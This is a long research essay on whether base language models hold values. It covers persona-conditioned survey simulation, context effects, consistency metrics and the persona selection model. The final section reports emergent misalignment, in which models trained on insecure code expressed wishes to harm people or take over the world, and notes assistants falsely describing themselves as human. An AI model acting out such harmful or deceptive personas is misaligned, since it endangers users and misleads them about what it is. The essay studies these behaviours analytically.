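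| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Group given as an earlier answer | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Group given in the first person | 0.193 | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.143 |
| Instruction to answer as the group | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.209 |
| After training on survey data | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
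| Human sampling floor | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Before training, the smallest model barely beat the uniform baseline, and only with one of the three wordings. The largest closed 27% of the gap between that baseline and the human floor with its best wording, but did worse than the baseline when told to answer as a member of the group. So how the prompt named the group could matter more than which group it named. Training cut the distances by 32% to 40% relative to the best of these prompts, less than the 46% in the paper's abstract. On questions from the General Social Survey, which another organisation runs, the cut was about 40%.

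A model could improve in this way by learning what Americans in general think, without using the group named in the context. To check, Suh and colleagues compared each educational group's real answers with the model's answers for every other educational group. People with similar schooling tend to give similar answers. Llama 2 7B's answers didn't show this pattern before training, which suggests that the group labels were not steering them. After training, its answers did show the pattern, even for four educational groups left out of the training data.

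Suh and colleagues suggest that the labels worked so badly at first partly because pretraining text seldom states a writer's group and opinion together. People who write about gun laws rarely begin by giving their level of education, so the label is poor evidence about who will write next. During training, the model learns the link between group and opinion from the surveys, so its accuracy afterwards is no longer evidence about whose opinions the base model had absorbed.

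### Context that nobody meant as a clue

Any text before a question can be evidence about the speaker, even text that a researcher considers neutral. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) studied this unintended conditioning in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, using psychological questionnaires about personal and cultural values. Before each question, they placed either an encyclopedia paragraph about a style of music or a short conversation about a topic such as chess or grammar. In another experiment, they rewrote the questions as computer code or a configuration file.

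The format and the topic of conversation each shifted all ten personal values and all six cultural ones, and the music paragraphs shifted all but three of the sixteen. Questions laid out as C++ code produced lower scores for benevolence than questions in a chat, and a conversation about jokes produced higher scores for indulgence than one about grammar. Kovač and colleagues repeated each questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options, so reordering alone does not explain these shifts. They were often much larger than the changes psychologists have measured in people over eight years of early adulthood.

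These experiments used ChatGPT, a post-trained model. Under the mixture account, a base model's answers should shift in a similar way, since people who write C++ are not a random sample of writers and much of the text in a code file expresses no values. But an assistant's answers might shift for other reasons, so the experiments don't establish how far a base model's would.

Kovač and colleagues also measured intended conditioning in 16 models. They told each model that the speaker cared a great deal about certain values, then calculated how much higher its average score was on those values than on the others. On personal values, ChatGPT reached 0.68 out of a possible 1. LLaMA 65B, the clearest case of a base model among the 16, reached 0.09, while an instruction-trained Llama of about the same size reached 0.52. Three small OpenAI models, Ada, Babbage and Curie, scored close to zero, but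 they may not have been base models, because OpenAI offered models under those names both with and without instruction training.

The test suits assistants better than base models, so it is weaker evidence that base models are hard to steer than it first appears. It counts only the answer letter the model prefers, and a base model's choice of letter often depends little on the content of the answers. One version of the prompt also addressed the model as "you", as people do with assistants. The other introduced a list of answers from a certain kind of person, which is closer to an ordinary document. LLaMA 65B did better with this second version on two of the three questionnaires, though its best score was still only 0.11.

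### The language of the question and the answers before it

Language is one of the strongest clues to who is writing, and a researcher has to write the prompt in some language. Arora and colleagues (2023), cited by Kovač and colleagues, translated a values questionnaire and found that the language affected the answers of smaller pretrained models. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese, which fits the same pattern, although those models were post-trained.

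Language is an imprecise way to choose a country. A question in Spanish gives more weight to writers in Mexico, Spain and Los Angeles, and the translation itself may change what the question means. The alternative is to ask in English and say that the speaker is Mexican, which may favour English-language writing about Mexicans. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* suggests that asking questions in a region's own language might represent its people better, but it tested only English.

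Earlier answers in an interview give more specific evidence of a speaker's views than demographics do. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Hwang and colleagues (2023) in which people with the same basic demographics agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5. No model could predict where they differed from those demographics alone. Three past opinions on subjects close to the new question helped a language model as much as a full demographic profile plus ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions.

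Fröhling and colleagues looked more closely at which facts to include. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six models, at least the largest of which was post-trained. For each question, they described every respondent by five of their other survey answers. Descriptions worked better when the five answers were selected with ordinary statistics on the survey data than when they were selected by a language model. Models given descriptions were also more accurate on questions that divided people than on questions with near agreement, while the reverse was true of models without descriptions. This makes sense, since a model can answer a question on which nearly everyone agrees without knowing who is speaking.

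Fröhling and colleagues also report that Hu and colleagues (2026) found base models did best on tasks where human responses varied widely, while instruction-trained models did best where responses varied little. If this holds for opinion surveys, base models are the better choice for questions where the choice of speaker matters most.

Moon and colleagues asked their questions in series, so the model saw all the answers it had already generated. This is risky because an early answer that doesn't fit the life story becomes evidence about the speaker, and later answers may stay consistent with the mistake.

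### Whether a person's answers fit together

Matching a population's answers one question at a time is a weak test of whether the context has selected people from that population. Suppose half the public supports each of two policies on different subjects, and 30% support both, a correlation of 0.2. A simulated public in which people follow a party line could match the real one on each question and still contain the wrong mix of people, with 45% supporting both policies, a correlation of 0.8.

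Moon and colleagues applied a test of this kind to base models. They calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions for real and simulated respondents, then measured the overall difference between the two sets. With the best-matched life stories, that difference was 2.0 to 2.9 times as large as the one between random halves of the human sample. They also reported Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when respondents' answers to a set of questions are more consistent with one another. For Llama, it was 0.71, 0.65 and 0.74 in the three surveys, against 0.78, 0.64 and 0.83 for people. The simulated respondents' answers were therefore about as consistent as real ones in one survey and somewhat less so in the other two, but the correlations between questions still differed considerably from those in the human data.

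*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested whether opinions that rise and fall together across human groups also do so across simulated ones. It compared average answers to 175 World Values Survey questions across ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. The models, all post-trained, were Phi-3-mini-Instruct, which was told which group to represent, and OpinionGPT, a set of versions of a Phi-3 model, each trained on Reddit posts from one group.

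OpinionGPT came closer than the instructed model to the human answers on single questions, but it was worse at reproducing the relationships between questions. Its correlations across questions matched the human ones with a coefficient of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the instructed model and 0.999 for two random halves of the human data. The researchers suggest that training a separate version for each group may have made the groups differ in ways that real groups do not. With only ten groups, the test shows how populations differ but does not show whether individual respondents are coherent.

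Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested individual respondents and found the opposite error to Moon and colleagues. They gave three recent models descriptions of real Americans' demographics, party and ideology. Qwen3.8-27B was instruction-trained, and GPT-6.1-Sol is a closed commercial model. Gemma 4 was very likely post-trained too, because it put over 99% of its probability on the answer options, as Qwen did. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people's answers, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol showed the strongest effects, but it answered all of a person's questions at once, while the other two models answered them separately.

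Adding a life story or raising the randomness of sampling reduced these correlations, but often for a bad reason. Random answers weaken any correlation. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of two questions, meaning the correlation between a person's answers when asked twice, the standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Suppose real people's stable opinions on two issues correlate at 0.3 and their answers have a reliability of 0.8. Their answers would then correlate at 0.24. Simulated people's answers would show the same correlation if their stable opinions correlated at 0.6 but their reliability were only 0.4. Bang and colleagues found this kind of trade-off between correlation and reliability in Qwen. With the usual remedies, its simulated people were 33% to 59% as reliable as real people, and 15% to 18% of their answers crossed the midpoint of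 the scale when the question was repeated, compared with 8% of real people's answers after ten days.

Reliability, meaning how consistently repeated runs give the same answer, measures how far a context has narrowed the mixture of possible speakers. If the text before a question fits many people, a second run may draw a different person and give a different answer. A context that picks out one person with firm views should produce the same answer each time. By this measure, a label such as "a 45-year-old Republican" still fits many people with different views. Low reliability can also come from a single speaker who wavers, so the measure works best for questions on which people are known to have steady views.

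Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person lasting traits that cut across party, such as a level of interest in politics and issues on which the person departs from the party line. They also sharpened each person's answers to make them more consistent, and adjusted the totals within each party to match those of a separate half of the survey's respondents. At 90% of human reliability, the error in Qwen's correlations on their main survey was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between human samples. Adding irrelevant details such as hobbies did not produce the same gain, so longer descriptions alone don't explain it.

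The evidence doesn't show whether post-training makes simulated people too consistent and base models make them not consistent enough, because the studies differed in context as well as model. Moon and colleagues used life stories with base models, while Bang and colleagues mainly used labels with post-trained ones. When Bang and colleagues tried freely written life stories on Qwen and Gemma, the correlations between unrelated issues fell to about two thirds of the human level. Testing labels and life stories on a base model and its post-trained version, and measuring reliability each time, would separate the effect of the model from that of the context.

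### Labels and people who write little

A label can fail in a way that more accurate survey weights will not repair. The word "Republican" appears in text by Republicans, but also in text by journalists, opponents and novelists. Suppose that 45% of Republicans support some policy, while only 15% of the Republicans whom other people describe in their writing do. If other people wrote three quarters of the text in which the label precedes an opinion, the model's estimate would be

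$$0.25 \times 0.45 + 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.225$$

or half the true figure. The model would have predicted its training text correctly, and the resulting answer would be a stereotype. Exaggerated party differences like those in Bang and colleagues' results are what one would expect if this happens often, although post-training could also produce them. A life story may avoid some of the problem because it resembles what people write about themselves. Moon and colleagues deliberately kept their opening request simple, since academic language drew out more highly educated narrators.

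Both methods have little material to draw on when a group has written little. In the survey on food and medicine, Moon and colleagues' best-matched stories gave Llama a distance of 0.200 for people aged 18 to 49 and 0.303 for those aged 65 or over. The distance was 0.233 for white respondents and 0.311 for everyone else. Smaller human samples account for only a little of these differences. Moon and colleagues think the model produces too few suitable narrators from smaller groups, which leaves poorer matches, and they propose sampling more stories from those groups.

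More stories would help if the model has learned how these people think but rarely writes as them. They would not help if these people's writing is missing from the training data, or if the members of a group who write online hold different views from those who don't. Reweighting by age or race can't correct for that difference, because it still uses the views of those who write online to represent the whole group. Researchers then have to get the missing opinions by interviewing or surveying the people the simulation was supposed to replace.

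## Can "the base model's values" be given a definite meaning?

The same base model can answer a survey question as a union organiser or as a business columnist, depending on the context, but the phrase "the base model's values" implies a single set of values. To give the phrase a definite meaning, a researcher needs a rule for deriving one set from these different answers. The main candidates are to use the default answer to one standard prompt, an average over many contexts, the opinions in the training text, whatever stays constant across contexts, or the whole mapping from contexts to answers.

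A satisfactory rule would pass three tests. It would give a unique result, that result would be stable when details unrelated to values change, and knowing it would help someone predict or decide something. The minimum-wage question shows how hard this is. L authors again say yes with probability 0.9 and R authors with probability 0.2, and the question now appears in four contexts (with invented weights):

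| Context | Weight on L authors | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with a member of the public | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Forum thread | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Union newsletter | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Business column | 0.1 | 0.27 |

### One prompt or many

The simplest rule is to pick a standard context $c_0$ and define the model's values as its answers there. If $M(\cdot \mid q, c)$ is the answer distribution for question $q$ in context $c$, the rule is

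$$V(q) = M(\cdot \mid q, c_0)$$

The model narrowly favours a higher minimum wage if the interview is the standard prompt, and narrowly opposes one if the forum thread is. Choosing a standard gives a unique answer, but only because we stipulated which prompt counts. Chemists also stipulate a standard pressure when they quote boiling points, and those figures are useful because known laws relate them to boiling points at other pressures. No known law does this for base models' answers to different prompts. In OpinionQA, shuffling the answer options was enough to change which party davinci matched better. The answer to a standard prompt is still useful for predicting what a model will do with that prompt and for comparing models on it.

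Averaging removes some of this dependence:

$$\bar V(q) = \sum_c \mu(c)\, M(\cdot \mid q, c)$$

Here $\mu(c)$ is the weight the researcher gives to each context. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) worded each question in about five ways. A question about the morality of euthanasia, for instance, begins with "Do you think" in one wording and "In your view" in another. Averaging over wordings like these cancels some of the quirks of any single wording.

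The wordings of a question are easy to list, but there is no natural list of contexts. With equal weights on the four contexts above, the average probability of a yes is 0.53. Without the union newsletter it is 0.43, and no fact about the network determines whether the newsletter belongs on the list. The weights have to come from the researcher's purpose. A company that wants to know what a model will write in its own product could take them from its usage records, and the average would then estimate how often the model will answer yes in that product. The company should also report the spread, because an average of 0.53 could come from a model whose probability of a yes is 0.53 in every context or from one whose probability ranges from 0.27 to 0.83.

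### The opinions in the training text

A researcher could average the model's probability of answering yes across contexts, weighting each context by how often it occurs in the training text. If the model has learned that text perfectly, this average equals the share of yes answers in that text. The researcher could then skip the prompts and define the model's values as the opinions in its corpus.

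That definition has fewer arbitrary details, but it isn't unique either. The party balance in Jiang and colleagues' collection, for example, depended on whether one counted people or tweets. There is also no agreed way to count the views of a novelist's villain, or a news report that quotes both sides.

A more serious problem is that the definition describes the data rather than the model. It gives the same values to every model trained on a given corpus, even a model too small to have learned much from it. Minder and colleagues trained two models on the same text in different orders, and the two expressed different values after the same post-training, yet the definition would treat them as identical. The opinions in a corpus are better used to explain a model's answers than to define its values.

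### What stays the same

We usually think of values as what a person holds on to when circumstances change. A definition based on this idea would count only the answers that a base model gives in every context. On contested questions this would probably leave nothing, since a context can always introduce a speaker who holds the opposite view. A researcher can restrict the definition to a stated set of contexts, but then the result depends on the choice of contexts as much as the average did. The example model's answer hardly changes between the interview and the forum thread, but it changes a great deal when the newsletter and the column are added.

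If we define a model's values by their constancy, we also count traits that nobody would call values. One of the most constant features of the small base models in the census study was their preference for the letter "A".

Perhaps the constant part is inside the network and isn't directly visible in the answers. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for something like this in two post-trained models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and used the choices to estimate a utility score for each task. Then they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict the scores. On tasks left out of the training data, the probe's predictions correlated with Gemma's scores at about 0.87.

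The researchers then asked Gemma to play other characters. An evil character's preferences had a slightly negative correlation (−0.15) with those of the default assistant. Yet the predictions of the probe trained on the assistant, when applied to the network's activity during the evil role, correlated positively (0.24) with the evil character's preferences. The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones when Gemma played the assistant, and did the reverse when Gemma played the evil character. Pushing the network's activity along the probe's direction also changed what each character chose. Averaged over six characters, how often they picked a given task went from about 5% to 95%.

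Gemma's characters seem to share some of the machinery for ranking tasks, but the ranking itself depends on the character. Gilg and colleagues looked for an underlying preference that stays the same across characters and found no clear evidence of one. The sharing also has limits, since the same steering method did not work on Qwen, and a probe did not transfer between Qwen's default assistant and a version trained to be sadistic. These experiments can't establish whether base models are similar. If they are, an ability to represent what the current speaker wants, rather than a set of values, stays constant in them.

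We can find a more modest kind of constancy by comparing two models. If the second model's probability of answering yes is 0.05 higher than the first's in all four contexts, we can accurately say that the second leans more towards a higher minimum wage across those contexts. This claim about the models doesn't depend on deciding which context reveals what either of them "really" thinks.

### The whole mapping

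The last candidate is the function that maps each context to a distribution over answers. It is unique, and it changes only if someone changes the model's parameters. It also contains all the information that the default answer and the average leave out. For example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 in all four contexts has the same interview answer as the model in the table, but a very different function.

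Nobody can write out such a mapping in full, so it has to be summarised. In the example, the summary is the formula for the probability of a yes, $0.2 + 0.7w$, where $w$ is the weight on L authors. For a real model, under the mixture account, a similar summary consists of the author weights and each author's answers. This summary becomes less accurate the further the model departs from an ideal mixture.

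The example model's mapping is better described as "knowledge of who says what" than as "values". There is some reason to call it "values", since calling a person generous also describes a mapping, from situations to what the person would do. But we call that mapping generosity because the person would act generously in most of those situations. The model's mapping contains both support for a higher minimum wage and opposition to one, along with the circumstances in which each appears, and nothing in it favours either.

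### Beliefs of the authors and beliefs of the whole

Andreas gives a general reason why all attempts to find the model's own view might fail. Some earlier work had attributed beliefs to a language model as a whole and tried to make those beliefs more consistent. He objects that if a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we have no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. He argues that beliefs exist only for the individual authors whom the model represents in a given context. Santurkar and colleagues likewise do not attribute the opinions they measured to the model.

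As stated, the argument is too broad. Authors who disagree about the minimum wage still agree about many other things, and on those points the model's answer may be nearly the same in every ordinary context. Knowing the facts also helps to predict text by people who disagree, since they live in the same world. Representing whether a proposition is true separately from whether the current author believes it could therefore improve a network's predictions. It is harder to see what would play the role of these shared facts for a contested value. The text provides only the authors' disagreement, and the model predicts it best by tracking who holds which view.

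Andreas's argument is thus at its strongest where surveys are most interesting. An old puzzle about voting makes it more precise. Suppose a government has a surplus, and the choices are a tax cut (X), more money for schools (Y) and paying off debt (Z). A context gives equal weight to three types of author:

| Author type | Weight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
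| 1 | 1/3 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | 1/3 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | 1/3 | Z | X | Y |

Asked to choose between X (the tax cut) and Y (schools), the model picks X with probability two thirds, because types 1 and 3 prefer X. It picks Y over Z with the same probability, because types 1 and 2 prefer Y, and Z over X, because types 2 and 3 prefer Z. Each author's ranking is consistent, but the model's majority choices form a cycle, so any single ranking we ascribe to the model will contradict at least one of those choices.

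This would matter to anyone who measured the model's values by fitting utility scores to its choices, as Gilg and colleagues did for tasks. Because the three options are symmetrical, the best-fitting scores are equal. Equal scores predict that the model will pick each option in a pair with probability one half, but it actually picks one of them with probability two thirds. From the scores alone, a researcher would conclude that the model is indifferent, although none of its authors is.

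Cycles are not inevitable. With these three types of author, a cycle exists only while each type has a weight below one half. If a sentence of context suggests a type 1 speaker and raises that type's weight to 0.6, the majority choices follow type 1's ranking exactly and the cycle disappears. Cycles also can't arise when all the authors' preferences fit on a single scale. If everyone agrees that Y is a compromise between X and Z, nobody ranks Y last, and the majority choices form a consistent ranking. Much political disagreement is roughly of this kind, so a base model's answers could easily look coherent.

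Even a coherent average wouldn't show that the model's answers express one speaker's values. If 60% of the weight is on authors who rank X, Y, Z and the rest is on authors who rank Z, Y, X, the model will choose X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z, each with probability 0.6. Those choices fit a single ranking even though they come from two opposed groups. One speaker who mildly favours the first ranking could produce the same three figures, just as one undecided author could in the minimum-wage example.

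### Why a committee is a poor comparison

We credit some groups with attitudes even when their members disagree. A court can find a company liable, and a party can favour a tax cut even though a third of its members would prefer something else. Some philosophers think such statements are literally true. If a party can have a view of its own despite its members' disagreements, it seems inconsistent to deny that a base model has one just because it expresses conflicting views.

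The party's view is more than a statistic because of how the party reaches it and what happens afterwards. A committee with the three rankings above would notice the cycle, perhaps when a member complained that this week's decision contradicted last week's. It could then settle the matter by some further rule, publish the result and expect its spokespeople to defend it. The party would then have a position, and anyone could criticize it for going back on that position.

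A base model has no comparable procedure. It computes each answer from one context, and nothing reconciles its answers across contexts. Pretraining doesn't reward such agreement between documents either, because documents by different authors contradict each other. The electorate is therefore a closer comparison than the committee. We can say that 53% of voters favour a policy without treating the electorate as an additional person who favours it, and we aren't surprised if its majorities on different questions conflict.

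Someone could write a program that puts the same question to a base model in many contexts, detects conflicts between the answers, and applies a rule to resolve them. It might be reasonable to say that the program and model together hold a position, but that position would depend on the rule as well as on the base model.

### People also change their answers

People's survey answers also vary with context. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) discuss a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions twice in 1980, six months apart. On relations with Russia and the level of government services, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. They also cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of respondents said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether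 American reporters should be allowed into Russia, 73% said they would.

Zaller and Feldman base their theory of survey answers on three axioms: most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues, they answer a question by averaging over whichever considerations are on their minds at that moment, and considerations they have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind. They reject both the view that many people have no real opinion and pick an answer almost at random, and the view that people have stable opinions which surveys measure badly.

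In their example, a teacher told an interviewer in May that the government should spend more because education was in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had become too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher had two sets of reasons and a different one came to mind each time, so neither answer was a lie or a random guess.

Zaller and Feldman looked for such conflicts in a 1987 survey that asked people to talk about the issues in their own words. When interviewers asked people right after they answered what had gone through their minds, 36% to 48% showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue. When interviewers had them stop and think before answering, about 75% did. The balance of the remarks people made right after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.7, although Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that this doesn't prove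 the thoughts caused the answers.

Their theory has nearly the same form as the mixture account. If $k$ stands for the considerations that come to mind, a person's probability of giving answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_k p(k \mid c)\, p(y \mid k, c)$$

with considerations in place of authors. Variation across contexts therefore can't be enough to show that a base model has no values, unless we are willing to say the same about the teacher. Nor are all human attitudes so changeable. Zaller later wrote that the fuller model he built on these ideas overlooks some less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape.

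A base model's answers clearly vary more widely than a person's. The order of two questions moved the answers about reporters by 36 percentage points, a striking result for people, while a ten-line backstory is enough to make GPT-3 answer as one party's voter instead of the other's. The wider range alone doesn't show that the model's variation is different in kind, since people can also answer as somebody else if we ask them to pretend.

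A person who has been pretending to hold a view can stop and tell us what she thinks, and we can check her reply against her later life, including how she votes and what she remembers saying. If she gave conflicting answers in two interviews and someone shows her both, she has a reason to reconcile them or admit to being torn. A base model has no context reserved for speaking on its own behalf. If a prompt says that the model will now give its honest opinion, the model treats that sentence as the start of another document and continues it according to who is likely to have written it. Two runs of the model share parameters but not text, so neither run can detect that its answer contradicts the other's. If a researcher pastes both answers into one context and asks for an explanation, any reconciliation comes from the character in that new text.

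The difference between a person and a base model seems to be one of kind, and it lies in what connects their answers rather than how much the answers vary. The roles one person plays share a memory and affect one another, unlike separate runs of a base model. A sceptic could argue that a person's "own" opinion is only another role, the one people play for pollsters. The sceptic may be partly right, but that role is still connected to the person's other roles.

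The connection can be partly measured. Zaller and Feldman report that "error" typically makes up half or more of the variation in people's answers to attitude questions, so stable differences between people account for at most about half. We can calculate a similar share for models. In the minimum-wage example, the second model's answers were 0.05 higher than the first's in every context. If we pool the eight answers, differences between contexts account for about 98.5% of the variance and the difference between models for about 1.5%. The model share could be much higher for real base models. For a fair comparison, the contexts would have to be as similar to each other as two interviews with the same person, which rules out using a teacher in one context and a business columnist in another. Even a high share would show only that the model has a stable tendency, as a thermometer that always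 reads two degrees too high does, and not that it has values.

### Consistent answers to reworded questions

Moore and colleagues treat consistency as a requirement for holding a value, and they tested whether large language models meet it. They used GPT-4 to help assemble more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared each model's answers across rewordings of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. They tested three base models with 34 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi families, along with post-trained versions of each. They also had 165 people answer some of the English questions.

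The table gives inconsistency across related questions on controversial American topics, where 0 means perfectly consistent.

| Respondent | Mean | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

At face value, the base model is the most consistent of the three. One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison between the two models, but the abstract matches these averages. The result will surprise anyone who expects a crowd of authors to be less coherent than a trained assistant.

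Much of the surprise comes from how consistency is measured. The measure compares whole answer distributions, so a model that splits its probability evenly on every question counts as perfectly consistent. Moore and colleagues chose it partly to distinguish such a model from one that gives firm but contradictory answers. Suppose one model's probabilities of supporting euthanasia on three related questions are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and another's are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. On the usual Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far a set of distributions is from its average, the first scores 0.005 bits and the second 0.314. The first therefore counts as far more consistent, even though it has hardly any view and the second has a recognisable view with one exception.

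The human figure has the opposite problem. People could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't say they were 55% in favour. Someone evenly torn on all three questions would often give contradictory answers. Moore and colleagues point out that the yes-or-no format makes people seem less consistent, so the difference between 0.29 and 0.12 does not show that base models are more coherent than people.

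The variation between topics is more informative. Post-trained Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, and people also varied a lot from topic to topic, as you would expect of someone with settled views on some matters and conflicting views on others. The base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2 on the same two topics and was about equally consistent across all topics, a pattern that fairly even answers to every question would produce.

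Steady answers would not have to come from the letter bias that affected smaller models. Moore and colleagues put the options in random order, so a model that mainly followed the letters would have switched sides and scored badly. They also left out models that couldn't handle the format and gave the base models a solved example to imitate. The low figure for base Llama 3 is therefore evidence of steady answers, but it doesn't show whether the steadiness comes from a stance or from the lack of one.

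The comparison between base and post-trained models also depends on the test. Base Llama 3 was more consistent across rewordings than its post-trained version, but the other post-trained models were more consistent than their base models. Moore and colleagues cite work by Röttger and colleagues that found several models fairly inconsistent across rewordings and between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In another test, Moore and colleagues added the name of a value to items from a standard questionnaire. Naming an unrelated value changed the answers more than naming the relevant one.

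Consistency across rewordings doesn't count against the mixture account. Two wordings of the euthanasia question provide almost the same evidence about who is writing, so an ideal mixture would give them almost the same answer. The account predicts large changes when the context points to a different speaker, and Kovač and colleagues saw considerable shifts after adding only an unrelated conversation before the question. A good test of the model's own values would have to keep the question the same and change the speaker. Moore and colleagues say their results don't mean the models represent any particular human values.

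### What would the values belong to?

Researchers may have been attributing the values to the wrong thing. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people who use a language model interact with a "quasi-agent" that has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are real mental states. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, regardless of what happens inside the system.

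*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) describes four things to which such states could belong: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of it, and the thread of a conversation. Chalmers rejects the abstract model and the hardware, and favours virtual entities tied to a conversation and the memory it provides. This fits how the systems work, since the abstract model is the same in every conversation while the apparent beliefs differ, and a single machine can serve many conversations at once.

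Congdon objects that this concentrates on the mechanics and neglects phenomenology, which is what it is like, if anything, to be the system. That is a fair objection to a theory of minds, but it matters less for surveys, because a pollster can count opinions without knowing what it feels like to hold them.

Chalmers writes about systems that people talk to. For a base model, the nearest equivalent of a conversation thread is a document, and a document can contain several people who disagree. In the story about Linda and David, both want the same job, so their desires can't both belong to the document as a whole. It makes more sense to ascribe them to the characters, which fits the distinction Marks and colleagues draw between a model and the characters it produces. Gilg and colleagues reason similarly about welfare. They suggest that having interests of one's own requires broadly consistent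 preferences, which makes personas better candidates than models for having such interests.

If the quasi-beliefs belong to characters, then a survey of a hundred interview continuations describes a population of a hundred characters, each with its own opinions. A multiple-choice question is worse, because the speaker gives only a single letter, which is too little behaviour to interpret as a belief. To find out whether anyone in the text holds a value, a researcher needs several answers from the same speaker.

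### What each definition allows a researcher to say

All five definitions can be made precise, so "the base model's values" can have a definite meaning. But they give different results for the same model, and in the minimum-wage example they differ even on whether the model supports an increase. The claims below use the corpus figures from the earlier example, in which L authors supplied two thirds of the text.

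| Definition | What a researcher can say | What has to accompany the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | "Given this interview opening, the model puts 55% on yes." | The full prompt and the method of reading the answer |
| Average over contexts | "Across these four contexts, the model puts 53% on yes on average." | The list of contexts, their weights and the spread of answers |
| Opinions in the corpus | "Authors who supplied this text would say yes 67% of the time." | The unit of counting, and access to the corpus |
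| What stays constant | "In all four contexts, this model leans 5 points further towards yes than that one." | The contexts, and a check that no preference for letters or positions explains the result |
| The whole mapping | "The model says yes much more often in a union newsletter than in a business column." | A statement of which part of the mapping the researcher tested |

None of these sentences states that the model wants a higher minimum wage. To infer that from any of them, a researcher would have to find a preference that stays the same when the speaker changes and that the model's answers to related questions support. A claim about one of the characters requires only that the character's own answers be consistent with each other.

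## What answers the survey after post-training?

When someone puts the minimum-wage question to a post-trained model in a chat window, the reply usually comes from the assistant persona. Marks and colleagues argue that it is safer to ascribe values to this character than to the network. In their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes a base model's version of the assistant as "pure roleplay" and adds that the basic picture stays true after post-training. If so, surveying a post-trained model is more like interviewing one character than polling the people who wrote the internet's text.

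### Training examples as evidence about a character

When a base model continues a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the dialogue fits many kinds of assistant, including rude and manipulative ones. Each post-training example pairs a request $x$ with an approved reply $y$, which Marks and colleagues treat as evidence. Characters who would have given that reply gain weight, and the others lose it. In the notation of the mixture account, the weight of a character $a$ after $n$ examples is

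$$p(a \mid \text{training}) \propto p(a)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, a)$$

Marks and colleagues doubt that this is all post-training does, but the formula helps explain some odd results. Suppose the weights are 98% on a careful assistant, 1.5% on a careless one and 0.5% on a malicious one (these figures are invented). Asked for ordinary code, they would insert a security hole with probability 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. A single training example containing such a hole raises the careless assistant's weight to 20% and the malicious one's to 16%.

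Real models show a similar effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on insecure code written in response to simple programming requests, models have expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. The effect disappears if the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. All three characters in the example would comply with such a request, so the reply no longer distinguishes between them, and their weights stay the same.

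Other evidence comes from assistants that talk as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Developers probably did not train for either remark, but both are natural if the network builds the assistant out of the people in its pretraining text. Researchers have also found traces of characters from pretraining text inside networks. In GPT-4o, one internal feature that controls emergent misalignment is active on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters.

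Some of these explanations were proposed after the results were known, and they are rather flexible. If models trained on insecure code had stayed well behaved, one could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. The internal evidence is harder to dismiss, although Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret, and so easier to find.

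The account applies to surveys only if the context gives the assistant a turn to speak. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file. A researcher who gives a post-trained model a bare questionnaire may therefore get a continuation of the document, much as with a base model.

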